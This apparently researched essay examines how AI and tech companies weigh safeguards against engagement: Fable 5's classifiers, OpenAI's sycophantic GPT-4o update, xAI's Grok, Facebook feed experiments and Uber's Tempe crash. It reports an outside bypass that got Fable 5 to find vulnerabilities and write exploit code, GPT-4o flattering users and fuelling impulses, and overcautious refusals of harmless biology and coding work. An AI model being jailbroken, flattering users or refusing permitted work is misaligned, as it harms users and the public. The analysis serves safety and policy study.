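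Anthropic withdrew the models three days after releasing them. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on both models on June 12, barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also attributes the suspension to a directive from the Department of Commerce.

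The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back first for a set of US organizations. Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed nothing special, because Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check it.

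The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Testers who scored Fable 5 in June had therefore measured a somewhat different product from the one on sale in July, even though the weights were the same. The company accepted a worse user experience to fix a missed danger that had become visible and damaging, whereas the usual pressure is to loosen safeguards.

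### How Anthropic narrowed the classifiers

Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so a user who slightly fools the classifier will usually reach only something harmless. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model, and at launch the biology classifier blocked almost all requests about biology. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

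Silicon Canals complained that a model sold for scientific research couldn't explain what a prion is without switching to a weaker model. It also quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, with advice from experts, then retrained it on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or study for a biology class, but it still handed over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on dangerous content, a much vaguer claim than the 85% figure.

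Anthropic changed its hacking classifiers in September. It announced that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1, but elsewhere in the same announcement it described the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure. Part of the drop came from a decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously refused to do. That policy change would have reduced interventions even if the classifier had become no better at telling requests apart. The model still hands over requests to write exploits or to test a network by attacking it.

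Independent tests suggest that safeguards interfered less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI found that Fable 5.1 needed a fallback on 23 of 267 tasks, or 8.6%, compared with the 20.9% that Anthropic had reported for Fable 5. The two testers used different set-ups, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output across its index, but that is a share of text and can't be compared with the earlier 8% of tasks. LatchBio still found Fable 5.1 refusing harmless biology tasks, and recommended turning on the fallback.

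A better fallback model also reduces the performance lost to each false alarm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in the summer, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as a response to complaints about Fable 5, including its fallbacks on harmless science questions. On one coding test, Opus 5 scored 70%, against 70.5% for Fable 5, at less than half the cost per task. When the classifiers block a biology request, it now goes to Opus 5, but blocked hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8. The gap between versions can now be very small. On a test of scientific research tasks, for example, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%.

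Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic redesigned the classifiers, cutting the extra computation they required to about 1% and their wrongful refusals to 0.05% of harmless queries. Fable 5's hacking classifiers follow the same general design, yet Fable 5 refused a far larger share of queries on science and coding tests. Better classifiers make fewer mistakes in applying a given rule, but the company still decides how much the rule forbids.

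Some safeguards can avoid refusals altogether by checking for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives Claude a short instruction after each response to assess whether the conversation was harmful. This takes little extra computation because the processed conversation is still in memory. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. That rate would be a bigger problem for a filter that blocks answers, whereas a false alarm here takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't affect the user's answer or the benchmark score. However, the user has already received the first harmful answer by the time the system can flag it.

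### What safety training costs

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 can't show whether the model lost any ability during safety training, because both versions went through the same training. Measuring that loss requires comparing a model before and after safety training.

Researchers call it the alignment tax. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured one at OpenAI in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They trained the language model GPT-3 to produce answers that people prefer, and its scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To limit the damage, they mixed some of the original kind of training text back in. Their training process tried to maximize

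$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the predicted human rating of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the model at the start of this stage. The $\beta$ term penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, and the $\gamma$ term rewards it for predicting ordinary text well. Test scores dropped when $\gamma$ was zero. A suitable positive value reversed most, but not all, of the drop, and human raters liked the answers about as much. This training mostly taught the model to follow instructions rather than to refuse dangerous ones, so the result is only loosely about safeguards.

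In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained models that could already reason step by step to refuse harmful requests. The models became safer but worse at reasoning. Training on curt refusals improved safety most and harmed reasoning most, while training on examples that reasoned about safety at length had a smaller effect on both. But in *STAR-1* (2025), Wang, Tu and colleagues found that training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples improved safety by an average of 40% and reduced reasoning scores by only about 1.1%. The loss in reasoning seems to depend heavily on the training data. Both groups used open models much weaker than Fable 5, so neither result shows how much performance a leading company loses today.

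### Refusals in user-voted rankings

Chatbot Arena ranks models by user votes rather than against fixed answers. Users type a request, see responses from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary responses, and less often than refusals made because the model lacked the technical ability to help. Users were more forgiving when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal gave a detailed explanation that fitted the request.

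These votes measure how satisfied the person asking was, and that person may have wanted something harmful. People whom the answer might have harmed don't get to vote. A ranking built on these votes therefore gives companies a reason to refuse less, even when refusing is correct.

The size of the penalty depends on what the user gets instead of the model's answer. Ratings of this kind usually convert a win rate $p$ against a given opponent into a lead of $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ points, so a model that wins 60% of its votes leads by about 70 points. If it starts refusing 2% of requests and loses all of those votes, its win rate falls to 58.8% and its lead to about 62 points. If a weaker model answers those requests instead and wins half of the votes, the lead falls only to about 69 points.

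## Product experiments and internal documents: safeguards weighed against engagement

Companies also measure how their own users respond to changes, usually through an A/B test. Staff give a new version of the product to some users chosen at random, leave a comparable group on the old version, and compare the groups' average behaviour after a few days or weeks. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests ChatGPT updates this way on a small number of users, comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and their patterns of use.

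### What an A/B test misses

Suppose a share $p_A$ of users on the old version do something, and a share $p_B$ of users on the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_B-p_A)^2}$$

users in each group. If half of a chatbot's users open it on a given day and an update raises that to 51%, 39,000 users per group are enough.

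Serious harm is much rarer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI sampled conversations after August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people. If an update increased that share by a fifth, to 0.084%, OpenAI would need about 616,000 users in each group to detect the increase. A test with 39,000 would probably miss it, even though it would affect another 112,000 people.

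For still rarer events, a test may find no cases. If none occur among $n$ users, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/n$. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A test on 40,000 people with no hospital admissions would have been compatible with up to about 37,500 admissions among all 500 million users.

Weighing safeguards against engagement requires measuring the harm. In early 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Short tests also end before slow harm appears. In one week's data, someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot looks like a satisfied customer. An A/B test on users also collects no data on other people, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered.

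Higher engagement can even accompany worse outcomes for users. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT hurt them. A randomized experiment by Allcott (2019) gives better evidence that more use doesn't always benefit users. People who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections knew less about the news, but reported greater well-being and used Facebook less afterwards.

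### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

In a 2020 survey, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Engineers then trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad, and to push those posts down the news feed.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes what happened next, drawing partly on an internal summary of the results. With the algorithm, users saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched how often users opened Facebook, which the company called sessions. The team wrote that the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and tried a different approach.

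The new version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds without reducing sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

A company that accepts no loss of sessions will reject any safeguard that reduces them, however much good it would do. Suppose a strong filter removes 30 of every 100 views of bad posts but reduces sessions by half a percent, while a mild filter removes 10 and doesn't reduce sessions. The company would choose the mild filter. Two experiments can't show whether Facebook followed such a rule or would have accepted a smaller drop.

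Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changed the news feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. That does not rule out time spent as the deciding reason among several. He added that the reporters' sources had no power to make these decisions.

Political concerns also reportedly limited some safeguards. Facebook's staff had built a tool to tell users when they had interacted with false news, and another to demote posts that attract many hateful comments. According to people familiar with the discussions, policy executives vetoed the expansion of the first and restricted the second to Facebook groups, because both would mostly have affected right-wing users or publishers. Guy Rosen, who ran the division responsible for cleaning up the platform, disputed this, saying that the notices hadn't worked as well as hoped and that the comment detector could punish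 publishers for what their followers wrote, or let hostile users bury a page by spamming it. Such false alarms would be a reason to limit the detector regardless of its effect on sessions.

Facebook's staff had long known that its ranking could do harm. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) reports that a 2016 presentation found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the site, and that the company realized its own algorithms had helped the groups grow.

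### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is unusually frank about how good A/B test results can outweigh human warnings. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI adjusts models like GPT-4o by having them write answers, scoring the answers on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

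For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while user ratings give them 6 and 9. If ratings count for a quarter of the total, both answers score 7.5. If ratings count for any more than that, training favours the flattering answer, much as a bonus for output draws effort away from safety in the multitask model.

Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

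OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, because automated tests and A/B tests can miss problems. Some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but in that case the review lacked information that the company's specialists had.

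OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of its testers' impressions. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users who had tried the model, but later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users complained immediately, and one got the chatbot to say that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about a day. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

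The test probably didn't fail for lack of users, because flattery this obvious isn't rare. By the formula above, detecting a rise in the share of flattering answers from 10% to 12% takes only about 3,800 conversations in each group. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI's published rules for its models included "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out.

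The company then changed its launch process so that problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability could block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase with volunteers in some cases, and notes on the known limitations of even small updates. The blocking rule matters most because it gives testers' judgement formal weight against good metrics, although someone still has to invoke it, perhaps just before a launch.

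OpenAI's rollback was also limited. The company replaced the version that had embarrassed it with GG, the March version, which was less sycophantic but had the same fault. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

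### Engagement targets and lawsuits at OpenAI

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, or how many a particular update caused.

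In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, a less flattering model that pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. Four employees said that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a "Code Orange", writing that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time Altman said the company could relax its restrictions because it had mitigated the serious mental health problems. Users could now choose a friendlier personality, and adults would get erotic conversations.

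The timing suggests a link, but a growth target doesn't prove that anyone loosened a safeguard to reach it. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether users return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The Decoder cites a stronger claim from the technology news site The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence when OpenAI tuned its finished models. This second-hand account relies on unnamed sources, so it deserves less weight than OpenAI's own statement about April.

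The most detailed court allegation comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules on self-harm to increase engagement. According to *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025), the July 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm. The May 2024 version barred it from changing the subject or ending the conversation, and from encouraging or enabling self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI introduced a list of disallowed content that didn't include self-harm.

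In February, OpenAI moved or reframed its ban on encouraging self-harm, which may have changed how the model behaved, but Ostrovsky found that the ban remained elsewhere in the same rules. *News Alert* (2025), a summary by the family's side, presents the change as reducing the ban to an instruction to take care in risky situations.

According to the family's summary, Adam also went from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. One person's history isn't enough to separate the effects of the new rules, the March update and his worsening condition. OpenAI denies causing his death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s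 Death by Suicide* (2025).

States have since made similar accusations. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. The eight complaints cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states share lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical, so they are closer to one set of allegations than eight independent ones. OpenAI responded that it has industry-leading protections for different ages, including parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

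### Grok and "user active seconds"

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also runs inside his social network X. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin describe a 2025 push to make Grok more popular. Two people told them that Musk championed a metric called "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to Grok, in meeting after meeting. They report that xAI, as part of the push, rolled back limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings about it. They drew on more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, people familiar with Musk's thinking, and company documents.

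Staff who reviewed Grok's output were originally told to skip sexual content so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it. Two people said this had changed by summer 2025. xAI also released an AI companion called Ani, which it instructed to act possessive and extremely jealous. It instructed other companions to leave users "wanting more" and to revive a flagging conversation. The reporters obtained these instructions, which are the most direct evidence in the case because xAI states in its own words that it aims to hold users' attention.

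X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the image tools could produce illegal sexual pictures of children or celebrities. In December, xAI merged its editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days ending January 8, 2026, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images of all kinds from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before Musk posted about the feature.

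Grok's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same part of December. This increase doesn't measure the effect of removing limits, because the scandal itself brought Grok publicity, Musk was promoting a new model, and there was no control group. Siddiqui and colleagues also don't quote anyone ordering the removal of an image safeguard to raise active seconds. Musk had wanted Grok to be edgier than its rivals, which is another possible motive for removing safeguards. He and xAI didn't respond to a detailed request for comment, but he had said publicly that he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal.

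The reporting therefore presents looser limits and a usage target as parts of one strategy, with good evidence for the companions and weaker evidence for the altered photographs. An A/B test on Grok's users would have done little to reveal harm to the people in those photographs, because they weren't part of the experiment and the users who requested the pictures got what they wanted.

### When caution fails users

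Companies make the serious counterargument that overcautious systems also fail people. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised that users could explore and debate ideas without "arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm still in place.

The argument that a model can protect people in distress better by talking to them than by refusing is strongest on suicide. The Raine family argues in its case that refusal is the safer rule, but someone in despair who gets only "I can't answer that" may get no help at all. A comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o by psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media offers some outside support for engaging. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, praised GPT-5 for offering advice suited to a person's condition instead of just recommending a crisis line.

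A model that keeps talking has to respond safely for the whole conversation. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long exchanges, and Vasan found that even GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages. The 2024 rule required the model to stay in the conversation, but its protections were weakest in long ones. The change could still have been right for most users. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to compare refusal with engagement in long conversations about self-harm, and a count of returning users doesn't do that.

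Overcaution explains much less of the other cases. HH's testers worried that the new model flattered people, not that the old one refused too much. Facebook's engineers reported lost sessions, not harmless posts pushed down by mistake. Refusing to undress a stranger in a photograph is not overcautious, because the user had no right to that image. A fall in use is poor evidence of false alarms, because people also leave when a safeguard correctly stops something they wanted.

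### What documents can prove about motive

Internal documents are good evidence of what people knew and when. They also record reasons for decisions, and a reason is stronger evidence when it embarrasses the person who gives it. OpenAI's admission that it launched HH because users liked it is therefore strong evidence of how the company made that decision. The admission doesn't show whether the people deciding wanted happier users or faster growth, since the test results gave them grounds to expect both.

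What a document can show also depends on who wrote it. The Facebook summary came from the team that ran the experiments, so it shows why the team tried a weaker version, but not why executives approved that version or whether they would have rejected the stronger one.

Whether Facebook rejected the strong version because it reduced sessions depends on whether it would have adopted that version if sessions had held steady. Its approval of a version that didn't reduce sessions suggests that it might have. But the versions also differed in how many posts they demoted and how strongly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sessions on the decision.

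Leakers and lawyers choose which documents to release, and the people who wrote a damning message may have argued for caution in hundreds of others. Complaints are even weaker evidence. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief". It sometimes cites press reports, and a claim that appears in both a press report and the complaint citing it is still only one piece of evidence.

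Courts can go further by forcing a company to hand over files that neither it nor an opponent selected. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and how it keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The most useful files would be the full set of A/B results and launch decisions, including updates that OpenAI rejected for safety reasons despite good metrics. Such records could also matter in the Raine case, where the family's lawyers must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. The lawyers have moved from alleging reckless indifference to alleging intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

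### Safeguards that companies kept at a cost

Companies sometimes give up usage for safety. On January 9, 2026, X was restricting Grok's image tools to paying users, although the separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). The New York Times found that the limit significantly reduced the number of images. X later banned users from prompting Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. By then the scandal was international, so this example is weak evidence of what the company would have done without public pressure.

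OpenAI also gave up measured engagement when it withdrew HH, which had beaten the other candidates on daily return. Again, the withdrawal followed public ridicule. OpenAI went further in January 2026, when it announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether on February 13. It kept to the plan despite a revolt by users who found the newer model cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. OpenAI had backed down once before over retiring the model, so keeping to the plan this time had some significance, but the loss was small for a company of its size.

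Facebook is the better counterexample, because internal research prompted the change. Its studies found that removing some of the rewards for engagement reduced reports of bullying and views of misinformation and violent content. It then stopped favouring political posts for the comments and reshares they were likely to attract, and gave comments and shares less weight for all posts, according to Tech Policy Press. A randomized study around the 2020 election gives some idea of how such changes affect engagement. It tested a more drastic step than Facebook's, removing all reshared posts from people's feeds. This substantially reduced the political news and untrustworthy content they saw, and also reduced their clicks and reactions, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

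## Accident investigation: the Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

For the Uber crash, there is evidence both of why the company weakened a safeguard and of what followed, which internal documents seldom show. Uber gave the NTSB the car's data, from which investigators reconstructed the crash to within tenths of a second. The agency's findings cover Uber's design and supervision but not bonuses or pressure from managers. Evidence about those comes mainly from a November 2018 Business Insider investigation by Julie Bort, based on internal emails and interviews with seven current and former employees.

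### The last 5.6 seconds

Just before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's software was approaching at 44 mph. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The software tracked the pedestrian all that time but couldn't correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. The NTSB timeline shows how often that happened.

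| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
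| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

When the software kept the same classification long enough to detect movement, it treated the pedestrian as travelling with the traffic, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

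At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it recognized an emergency.

### A second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.71 g, or for increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert. If the danger remained, the software braked up to those limits, but only if that would prevent the crash altogether. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

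Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it feared false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in unfinished software. The rule against braking merely to lessen a crash is harder to defend, because it meant the car would brake hard for a pedestrian only if it could still avoid hitting them.

In Tempe the delay lasted until 0.2 seconds before impact. The car lost about 4 mph in the final 1.2 seconds, largely because it was already slowing for a planned turn.

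Removing the delay alone might not have helped much. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg. Under Uber's limits, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, longer than it had before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let braking build up four times as fast. With that change and no delay, the car would have been going a little over 20 mph when it reached her, if she was still in its path. An engineer quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* similarly estimated 24 mph.

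### Volvo's own brakes

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove the car and switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two technical reasons for this: their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brake module could not prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems.

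According to KQED, the NTSB's preliminary report in May 2018 quoted Uber as saying that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Fortune (2018) gave this as the reason for disabling Volvo's system. The final report instead attributes the disabling of Volvo's system to the radar and brake conflicts, and the delay in Uber's own software to the fear of false alarms.

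Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. That was only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency, so most of the advantage came from braking hard and at once. Slowing down was enough to avoid her without stopping, because it gave her time to walk clear.

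Volvo had an interest in the result of its simulation, which assumed perfect sensors. The car was also traveling close to 43 mph, the highest speed for which Volvo designed its pedestrian braking. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

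The technical conflict was real, but Uber fixed it within nine months of the crash by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority.

### One operator and unwatched video

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to log anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made logging simpler and that the change let it run more cars. A company spokesperson told Matousek (*Uber employees were reportedly panicking*) that the second person had been there to collect feedback, not to ensure safety.

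That may describe the job accurately, but the second person also protected the public. The NTSB notes that a colleague in the passenger seat might spot a hazard and also reminds the driver to pay attention. A single operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Matousek, summarizing a New York Times report, writes that some employees warned managers at the time that one person might struggle to stay alert.

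Uber also filmed its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers reviewing the videos found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the rest. Managers usually checked a video only after somebody had reported a problem, and the company kept records only of checks that found a violation. Nobody can therefore tell whether phone use was limited to a few operators or common.

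Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the videos of the operator in the Tempe crash. On the night of the crash, a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down toward where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On her first lap of the route, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. That video would have given a manager grounds to take her off the road, but only live monitoring or earlier spot checks could have stopped that trip.

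### The demonstration ride

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in the summer of 2017 and considered closing the self-driving unit. Its leaders planned to take him on a ride around April 2018 and hold a large demonstration at the end of the year. According to Business Insider, in a document circulated in November 2017, the product team asked engineers to consider "rider-experience metrics" and allowed one "bad experience" per ride in the year-end demonstration.

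Uber called it a "bad experience" when a car braked too hard, jerked or did something else that might startle passengers (CityLab, 2018, citing BuzzFeed). In one week of March 2017, its cars averaged 2 miles between bad experiences. At that rate, one lap of the 11.2-mile route in Tempe would have produced five or six. The software had probably improved by November, but a developer still called the target "an awfully high bar".

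The metric counts hard braking for a shadow or a child as equally bad, which is the same fault as in a benchmark with only harmless tasks. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains why such a metric is appealing before a demonstration. A passenger will forgive one unnecessary stop, but after three will conclude that the car isn't ready.

Two days after the document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They gave safety as the reason, arguing that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator failed to take over and other drivers weren't paying attention. A few weeks later, Uber restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

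There is good evidence that unnecessary braking was dangerous. In Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*, former test driver Ryan Kelley describes three hours in Pittsburgh in December 2017 when the car braked hard for people walking on the sidewalk, leaving him with a pounding head and blurred vision. The manager responsible for safety tried the car himself and then suspended testing on that route. Uber later fired Kelley, so he has a grievance, but the suspension supports his account of the braking. The NTSB also lists 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode before Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed a sudden stop, and drivers also rear-end ordinary cars.

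Kelley's car was still braking hard a month after the email, which also suggests that the change was narrower than Business Insider made it sound. This fits the NTSB's description, in which the software could still brake at up to 0.71 g when that would prevent a crash.

The evidence that comfort influenced the engineers consists of timing and the opinions of insiders. An employee pointed out that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride. Business Insider's investigation said the decision "may have been motivated, at least in part, to please the boss", but the publication left out the "may" in a later summary. The cautious wording fits the evidence better. Engineers rarely devise and agree on a change to emergency braking in two days, so they may have been discussing it before the document arrived, and none of the published emails gives comfort as the reason. Still, a change that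 also made the ride smoother would have met less resistance than one that made it rougher.

Uber's leaders disputed the article as a whole. At a staff meeting transcribed in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, said reporters had been looking for "sensational bits". Khosrowshahi said the article wasn't a true reflection of the unit, but conceded, "We have screwed up." He didn't say whether the braking decision was one of the mistakes.

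### Miles and bonuses

Uber also judged its programme by how many miles the cars drove and how far they went between interventions. In one week of March 2017, operators had to take over about every 0.8 miles, according to Morris (2017). By early 2018 the goal was 13 miles, and Uber was struggling to meet it. Waymo, a rival, had reported more than 5,500 miles per intervention in California. Companies count interventions differently, but the gap was too large for that to be the main explanation.

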